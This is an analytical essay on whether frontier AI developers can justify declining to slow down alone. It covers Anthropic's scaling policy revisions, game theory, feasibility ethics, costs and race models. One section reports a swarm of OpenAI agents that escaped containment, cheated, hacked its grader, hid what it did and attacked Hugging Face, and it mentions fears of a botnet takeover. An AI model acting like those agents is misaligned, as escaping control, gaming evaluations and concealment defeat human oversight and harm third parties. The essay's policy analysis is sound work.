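# Judging AI developers that say they cannot slow down alone

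## What developers say when they decline to slow down alone

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that the technology is advancing too fast to be safe, but keep building it. They say that none of them can usefully stop while the others continue. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, urged an industry-wide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, but all four companies have kept building AI systems.

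These four are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Meta and the strongest Chinese companies are also frontier developers. In a unilateral pause, one such developer stops or delays work on more capable models without any promise that others will do the same. Pacing is a milder step that means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

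The companies describe their predicament as a collective action problem, in which each party does what looks best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Martin compares it to the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories each choose between pausing and continuing. Each would most like to continue while the other pauses, because it would then take the lead. Its second choice is for both to pause, its third is a race in which both continue, and its last is to pause while the other continues. Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so they race even though both would have preferred a joint pause.

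Anthropic's description of its own preferences does not quite fit a prisoner's dilemma. In *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the June call, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going even then, because it would do better by racing while the others had stopped than by stopping with them. A developer that would rather pause with the others than win alone is in what game theorists call an assurance game, where the main obstacle is trust. Reliable ways for developers to check on each other might be enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also calls for penalties.

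Someone who acts under this kind of pressure may be justified, wrong but excused, or wrong without excuse. An ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient aboard is justified, because the circumstances make the act permissible. A driver who runs it because a panicking passenger wrongly insists that someone is dying has endangered people needlessly, though it would be harsh to blame him much. A driver who runs it because he is late for lunch has neither a justification nor an excuse. A developer that says it had no choice may be claiming to be justified or only asking to be excused, and the two claims need different evidence. Whether it is justified depends on whether its rivals and alternatives really are as it describes them. If it is mistaken about those facts, it can still be excused if it made a reasonable effort to check them.

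### From the 2023 pause letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. That September Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. In June Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Amodei's first essay and the other leaders' replies followed on the weekend of 12 September.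 On 18 November the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) condemned Anthropic, which had called for the slowdown. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and promised that for 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called that offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

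The Hugging Face incident was a major reason for the September calls. In Martin's account, OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology when agents organised themselves, broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed what they were doing. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a postmortem. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

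A developer defending its place in the race can cite the incident as a case of a competitor losing control, which supports the argument that the frontier should not be left to others. But Amodei also reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and warns against treating this one as a single company's failure. If he is right, the distinction between careful and careless developers is too unclear to support some versions of this defence.

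### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy is the clearest written example of the reasoning, because the company has published every version and readers can see when the argument was added. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that govern work with dangerous pathogens. Each level of dangerous capability required matching safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet those requirements. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic said in a footnote that it would exclude other companies' language models from the baseline against which it measured risk, so a catastrophic risk from a competitor's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

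In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, Anthropic called its pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. But the policy had an exception, which Williams and Freund examine in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but they also think Anthropic let people believe otherwise.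 Whether it broke a promise remains in dispute.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, split the company's safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry, about which it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened future ones, including security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It added regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and a few promises that depend on what competitors do. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts from weaker ones and will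 raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

In the policy, Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that overall risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. It wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

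In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some safeguards were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report a further reason, that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

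Most of these grounds have little to do with rivals. Even if Anthropic had no competitors, it could not implement a safeguard that needs a government's help on its own, but it could then choose not to build the model that requires the safeguard. Only the competitive argument is meant to rule out that choice, so the case for not slowing down alone depends mostly on that argument.

It is also the least tested part of the case. After describing a developer that pauses while others press on, Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The same sentence appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which the company still listed as current on 2 December. The written policy therefore rests on a forecast. A company may sensibly plan for such a situation before it arises, but a forecast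 needs different support from a report of something that has happened.

Version 3.4 also sets out what Anthropic must show if it relies on the forecast. The company may decide to go ahead partly because its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If it does so while judging industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits continuing brings, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, must both approve the report. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of its commitments requires it.

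### What other developers have said

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar reasoning into their frameworks before Anthropic's February change. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and committed to acknowledging any adjustment publicly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless they are widely adopted, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether other developers did too.

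Martin finds the same attitude behind the September 2026 statements. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and he extends the point to Google and xAI. He also describes a financial pressure that the companies' safety documents mostly leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the calls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that safety concerns would delay his company's share offering, which is some sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The leading company may have the most to lose by slowing down, or the most to gain from rules that preserve its lead.

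All four companies are American. Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Anthropic committed only to the first, and it treats the other two as steps no company can take alone.

### The defence as an argument

Gathered from these statements, the defence of a developer that keeps building has four factual premises and a moral one.

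1. Rivals will continue.
2. Stopping alone would leave the world no safer, or less safe.
3. Taking part lets the developer reduce the danger.
4. No better option is open to it.
5. Conduct that meets conditions 1 to 4 is permissible.

If all five hold, the developer is justified in carrying on. If one of the first four is false but the developer had good grounds to believe it, the developer can claim at most an excuse.

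Premise 1 can be true without premise 2. Rivals might continue but more slowly, for instance because they had been copying the company that stopped, or governments might react to the news while rivals continued. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted action on the problem. Even Favaro and Clark call a one-company pause "achievable immediately" and say that it "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, not that it is useless.

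Premise 4 is the easiest for a company to pass over, since there are other choices besides full speed and a permanent stop. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. This proposal may or may not be feasible, but anyone who asserts premise 4 has to explain what is wrong with it.

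Premise 5 is the moral premise. The other four describe a predicament, and they don't show what is permissible unless someone adds a principle about people who take part in a dangerous activity that would go on without them.

### Five versions of the defence

Developers rarely state the whole argument. They cite one consideration or another, and each depends on a different subset of the premises, though all depend on premise 4.

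The simplest version of the argument is that slowing down alone would be futile. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, and an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, agrees that it "would accomplish little". This version depends on premise 1 and only the weaker half of premise 2, that the world would be no safer. It doesn't depend on premise 3, but it does require a very permissive form of premise 5, in which taking part is acceptable if it makes no difference. It also gives a company no reason to continue except its own interest, because if stopping changes nothing, continuing changes nothing either.

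The harm-reduction version makes the stronger claim that careless developers would lead if the careful one stopped. It needs premise 1, the stronger half of premise 2, and premise 3, but it can rely on a more modest moral principle, that one may join a risky activity to make it less risky overall. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents it as Anthropic's founding idea, the idea that the world would be in less danger with a company that built AI carefully than if nobody had ever founded it. That comparison differs from the one in premise 2. Without Anthropic, the world would never have had its published safety methods or whatever effect it has had on competitors, but much of that would remain if the company stopped tomorrow. Evidence that the company has done good since its founding therefore does not show that stopping now would do harm.

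Amodei's "race to the top" is the influence version of the argument, in which a developer improves its competitors by example. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The argument depends mainly on premise 3. It is in tension with premise 1, because it requires rivals to respond to a good example, while premise 1 requires them to ignore the example of a pause. The premises can both be true if competitors copy practices that win them staff and refuse those that would lose them the lead, but then influence will be weakest over the safeguards that would set them back most. Amodei also concedes that a developer has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He says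 a company that is not leading can still have this influence, though less of it, so a developer could fall back somewhat and keep part of its influence.

The argument from lost benefits works differently. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. On this argument, stopping is bad even if it makes the world safer, so premise 2 has to be about overall welfare, and premise 5 has to let a developer trade risks to the public against benefits to the public. Premise 1 now works against the conclusion, because if rivals will build the same systems anyway, they will also deliver most of the cures, and the world loses little when one company withdraws. Lost benefits are a much stronger objection to a pause by everyone.

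The same is largely true of authoritarian rivals. One of Amodei's grounds for calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". For this to defend a single American company, premise 1 must hold of Chinese developers in particular, and premise 2 must be that the company's withdrawal would let them take the lead. But premise 1 presumably holds of its American competitors too, in which case the lead would most likely pass to one of them. The argument is stronger against a pause by all democratic countries at once, where the length of the American lead matters. Lifland starts from the same rivalry but reaches the opposite policy, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that an agreement with China is probably necessary because the lead over China is much shorter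 than that.

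## Checking whether the developer really cannot slow down

A developer that says it cannot slow down might mean that it would fail if it tried, that it would lose too much by doing so, or that slowing down would do no good. These claims need different evidence. Whether it would fail depends on who controls it, how much money it has and what contracts it has signed. Judging whether it would lose too much means weighing the lost revenue and staff against the danger of continuing. Whether slowing down would do any good depends mostly on how rivals and governments would respond. A developer with plenty of cash might be able to pause and still be right that pausing would do no good.

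In the November essay, Amodei combined two of these claims by calling a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Two of his reasons, AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely, are reasons not to want a pause, and they would hold even if every developer could stop tomorrow. His point about authoritarian states bears somewhat on feasibility, because those states might refuse to join a worldwide pause, but it does not show that one American company is unable to stop. In the same sentence, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to doubt that AI could be built safely, "we would stop", a promise that only a company able to stop can make. His position seems to be that Anthropic could stop but should not, and that the world as a whole probably could not. Quoting "infeasible" as his excuse for Anthropic would therefore be a mistake, whether the aim is to attack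 the company or to defend it.

### Unable or unwilling

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about, and turns this into two tests. The strict test is pass or fail. An outcome is feasible for someone only if bringing it about would not break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. The graded test ranks outcomes by how likely the person would be to succeed if they tried, given soft constraints such as economic pressure, institutions and culture, which make success less likely but can change. *Feasibility* (2016), an Oxford working paper, quotes Brennan and Southwood's definition, "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". By this definition, learning to swim can be feasible even for someone who never takes a lesson, because he might well learn if he tried.

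No hard constraint prevents a company from choosing not to start a training run, so a unilateral pause is feasible in the strict sense, and the disagreement is about how feasible it is. A six-week delay is more feasible than a two-year stop, and a stop by one company is more feasible than a stop by every company in the United States and China. If a developer says slowing down is infeasible but doesn't say for how long or for whom, nobody can check the claim.

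A prediction that a developer will not slow down is not evidence that it can't, because whether it can depends on what would happen if it tried. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) grants for the sake of argument that people have no duty to do what they can't do, but he denies that unwillingness cancels a duty. He defines people as able to do whatever they "would tend to succeed" at if they tried and kept trying. He imagines Joe, who cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help her. Joe would tend to succeed if he tried, so he can help her and may well have a duty to. Estlund also mentions men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Other people may have to plan around these men, but the men still have a duty not to discriminate. Similarly, a government should plan for developers that will not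 slow down voluntarily, but those developers can't use the government's prediction as a defence.

Southwood argues that Estlund's argument fails, although in a way that suggests a different defence of the same duties. Estlund (2015), *Reply to Wiens*, answers a critic who denied that people can be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do. The dispute is hardest to settle for deep human motives, such as the attachment that would stop most parents from surrendering an infant to the community, as Plato's ideal city required. Companies don't have motives of that kind. A company's motives depend on its goals, its contracts and the way it pays people, and the people who run it can change all of these.

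A company also consists of many people, so it matters which of them supposedly cannot slow down. Suppose a chief executive ordered a one-year pause and the board dismissed him for it. He tried, did not give up, and failed, so on Estlund's test he was unable to pause the company. The board could have paused it but did not want to, so the chief executive would have an excuse that the company lacks.

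A developer might foresee its own failure, expecting to announce a pause, lose customers for two months and then give in. Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student asks someone else and gets a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees and then doesn't review it, the student gets no offer. The professor could review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because agreeing would actually lead to a worse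 outcome, while possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, but they do not excuse Procrastinate. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they accept that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. They argue that Procrastinate can still meet every obligation, because saying yes and writing would make it false that Procrastinate would fail to write after saying yes, which would remove the reason for saying no. On this view, a developer that knows it would abandon a pause perhaps shouldn't announce one, since others would rely on a promise it was going to break. But it still ought to pause and see the pause through. It can also make failure less likely, for instance by letting an outside body decide when the pause ends.

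This argument doesn't apply to predictions about rivals. Procrastinate's failure is her own free choice, but OpenAI's next decision is part of the circumstances in which Google has to act, so both actualists and possibilists can take it into account. The case counts against a developer only when the expected failure is its own, because its board, founders or managers would give in.

### Where the constraints come from

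Many of the pressures on a developer come from its own earlier decisions. Someone who spends his rent money on a holiday really can't pay the landlord, but the landlord can still blame him. Before accepting a constraint as an excuse, one should find out who imposed it, whether the developer took it on knowingly, and what would loosen it.

Anthropic can hardly use company law as an excuse for not slowing down. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares, explains that it is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets them pause at the stockholders' expense, though it does not require them to. The founders chose this legal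 form. Even in an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors have wide discretion over strategy, and courts rarely overrule business decisions made carefully and in good faith.

Outside shareholders would also find it hard to force Anthropic to go faster. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share, through a separate company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, a small group of people who have warned about AI for years could slow Anthropic down, and they can't claim that outside shareholders outvoted them.

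Investors can put pressure on a company without outvoting anyone. They can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Anthropic decided to take on public shareholders, and with them this pressure, when it already knew that it might want to slow down. It submitted its draft filing on 1 June, which Anthropic (2026) described as giving it "the option to go public", and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for an industry slowdown only days later. A defender can reply that frontier AI is so expensive that a careful developer must raise money from somebody. Even if so, the pressure results from the developer's strategy of being at the frontier, and the developer has to show that this strategy is worth it.

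The stock listing also made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. The company raised $81 billion in November in what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest initial public offering on record. A company with that much money can survive a bad quarter more easily than one that has to go back to investors every few months.

Anthropic could further reduce the pressure on it by telling investors in advance that it may give up revenue for safety. It has done some of this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business, and that the company acknowledges its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit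 status might lead some investors to discount the stock, which would mean that they had already priced in some restraint. But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, it missed a chance to prepare its shareholders for a pause.

There is some evidence of how investors would react to a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Technology stocks were recovering at the time and MSCI had included the company in its large-cap indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it does make it hard to argue that they punish every delay.

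The largest financial constraint is probably the commitment to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion for Anthropic. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic signed these computing contracts voluntarily, and it could ease the burden by renegotiating them or leasing spare capacity to others. But the most likely customers for that much capacity are other AI developers, who would use it to catch up.

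Losing staff is a less certain danger. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might leave for a rival, and the developer cannot stop them. But it decides whom it hires and what it tells them to expect. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. People like that may be more likely to leave if the company never slows down. Staff can also do other work during a delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. This is only weak evidence about a long pause, because people who accept a new assignment for a few months might not accept it for two years.

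Government pressure is the only constraint in this group that comes entirely from outside the developer, and Anthropic has faced more of it than most. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let them use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic can't remove this pressure by itself. The courts might, but their rulings so far conflict. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

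But the dispute was about what the government may do with Anthropic's models, not how fast Anthropic builds them, and nobody ordered it to train a new one. The episode shows that a developer can refuse a very powerful customer and accept the consequences, which makes it harder to believe that the same developer cannot resist ordinary commercial pressure. It also shows why a company might hesitate to anger the government again.

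A law that slowed every developer would loosen most of these constraints, because customers, staff and investors would have no faster American company to go to. Amodei proposes such a law. Radar Digital reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has criticised the computing threshold in Anthropic's regulatory proposals, arguing that it could affect smaller developers. Agreements between companies might have some of the same effect, if competition law allows them.

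### What a 60-day delay would cost

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue delays a new model by 60 days and loses a tenth of its sales to rivals in the meantime. A tenth of its sales is $5 billion a year, and 60 days is about a sixth of a year, so it loses about $0.8 billion in revenue. It might save a little by serving fewer customers, but not much if it has already contracted to pay for the computers.

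Some of those customers would never come back. If the developer permanently lost 2% of its sales, that would cost it another $1 billion a year, and more if the business would otherwise have grown. After ten months, the permanent loss would exceed the temporary one. The estimate therefore depends much more on how loyal customers are than on what happens during the 60 days.

Anthropic is somewhat larger than this imaginary company. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. The same temporary loss would cost it about $1.1 billion. That is around 60% of its adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion for the quarter, but less than 1% of the $131 billion it had on hand before its shares began trading. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this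 was an accounting effect of revaluing the company's notes as its stock went up, and that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. A developer with a real operating loss would have less room to slow down, since every lost sale would add to what it has to raise from investors.

The assumed loss of a tenth of sales may be too low. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, and much of that growth may have depended on new models. If growth stopped for 60 days and then resumed at the same rate, sales would be about a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been. That gap would be more than $4 billion a quarter and would widen as the business grew. But Anthropic would still be selling as much as before the delay, so it could afford to forgo that growth for two months.

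It is not clear that Anthropic could afford to pause for two years. Its commitments of $800 billion are about twelve times its present yearly revenue, so it can only pay for them if it keeps growing very fast or if investors keep lending. If a pause lasted long enough, the company would run out of money, and "it would cost us too much" would become "we cannot". A developer that relies on this argument should say roughly how long a pause it could afford. For Anthropic, the limit appears to be well beyond 60 days.

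Whether a developer should pay even a very large cost depends on what the money would achieve. A billion dollars is very little to spend on avoiding a catastrophe that the company itself thinks is possible, though it would be a lot for a precaution that achieves nothing.

### When developers have held back

The best evidence about whether a developer can slow down is what happened when one did. On 30 November Amodei announced several restraints, which apply to different stages of Anthropic's work:

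- Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. It will start in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Rojas describes this pause in the past tense, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports it as current.
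- It limited its own internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.
- It began the 14-day wait on capabilities research as a trial. Safety and alignment research is exempt if Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use. Radar Digital reports that the company may lengthen the wait.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. The company continues to sell its existing models, including two that it released on 9 November, and to do smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

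These measures show that "we cannot slow down" is false of Anthropic if it means that the company cannot slow down at all. Estlund warns that doing something once does not prove an ability to do it, since a person can draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck by luck. But Anthropic delayed its model deliberately, without waiting for its rivals to make the same promise. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow its frontier development on its own. Anthropic turned out to be a little less constrained than he had thought.

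A six-week delay does not show that Anthropic could stop for a year. It is short enough that customers would barely notice, and the company can make up part of the lost time. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it was otherwise ready to start in November, because it had not published a schedule. An embedded evaluator could check whether the computers and data were ready by then.

Anthropic has held back before. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. In the November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it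 in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has repeatedly been able to put safety ahead of its competitive position. That is to its credit, but it makes "we had no choice" less believable when the company didn't put safety first.

OpenAI has also delayed releases. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then published it that November. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing. The GPT-2 delay is weak evidence about competitive pressure because OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models. The GPT-4 delay is better evidence, although OpenAI had little competition at the time and launched ChatGPT during the delay.

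A developer can also have a long record of late releases without ever having slowed its research. A company that keeps a finished model to itself loses sales, but its researchers can use the model to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, partly because of the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. Of the cases here, only the delay in pretraining, the limit on internal use and the 14-day wait restrain the development of new capabilities.

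The 14-day wait is the most useful of these for testing what Anthropic means by "cannot", because the company has said what it would prefer. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has committed itself to only 14. Lost sales can't explain much of the gap, since the wait restricts research and Anthropic can sell a new model during it. More likely, Anthropic fears falling behind rivals that use their own new models for research immediately. It could support this by publishing how much faster its research goes with a new model than with the previous one. If the difference is small, a 60-day wait would barely slow its research. A large difference would give Anthropic a better argument for not waiting alone, but it would also mean that its models are speeding up their own development by as much as it fears.

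## Estimating what would happen if one developer stopped

Judging whether stopping would do any good means comparing the future in which the developer continues with the future in which it stops. This requires four estimates: the developer's lead (the time a rival would need to reach its present level of capability), how carefully each rival works, how much the developer's presence speeds rivals up, and how likely they are to stop too if it does. The phrase "someone else would do it anyway" combines all four into a single claim. Replaceability, the extent to which others would do the same work if this developer stopped, is a matter of degree, since rivals might do the work half a year later, less carefully, or only in part.

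The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer is as likely to be first to build an extremely powerful AI system as all its rivals combined. If the developer builds it first, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and if a rival does, it is 15%. While the developer stays in the race, the total risk is 10%, halfway between the two. If the developer stops and the rivals carry on, one of them is certain to be first, but with one fewer competitor they can take a little more care, so the risk is 12% instead of 15%. If the rivals stop as well, the risk is 1%, because somebody else may still build the system.

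If nobody would follow, stopping raises the risk from 10% to 12%. The risk from stopping falls by 0.11 points for each percentage point of chance that the others follow, so staying and stopping are equally dangerous when that chance is about 18%. A developer that puts the chance at 25% therefore makes the world safer by stopping, even though it thinks its rivals will probably carry on. If it puts the chance at 5%, it makes the world safer by staying.

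### Which estimates decide the answer

Changing one invented figure at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Risk if it stays | Risk if it stops alone | Stopping is safer if the chance that others follow is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| The developer's own risk is 1%, not 5% | 8% | 12% | 36% |
| The developer's own risk is 9% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| It has an 80% chance of being first | 7% | 12% | 45% |
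| It has a one-in-three chance of being first | 11.7% | 12% | 3% |
| Rivals take no more care after it stops | 10% | 15% | 36% |
| Rivals take much more care after it stops | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| A 5% risk remains even if everyone stops | 10% | 12% | 29% |

The effect of one developer stopping depends on how careful it is compared with its rivals, how likely it is to be first, and how its departure would affect the others. The risk that would remain if everyone stopped matters much less. If the developer is no more careful than its rivals, and they would not become more reckless without it, stopping can't make things worse, whatever else they do.

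A developer is badly placed to judge how careful it is. Every company could enter 5% for itself and 15% for the rest and conclude that the world needs it to stay in the race, but they can't all be more careful than one another. Amodei reports similar incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, which is a reason to keep the two figures fairly close until outsiders have measured the difference.

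The example also assumes that the developer must either race or leave for good. If it could stop for a few months and start again when nobody followed, it would take on much less than the extra two points of risk.

### The race model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The fall from 15% to 12% is a guess about how rivals behave when a competitor leaves, and formal models of races can help with that guess. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

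A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

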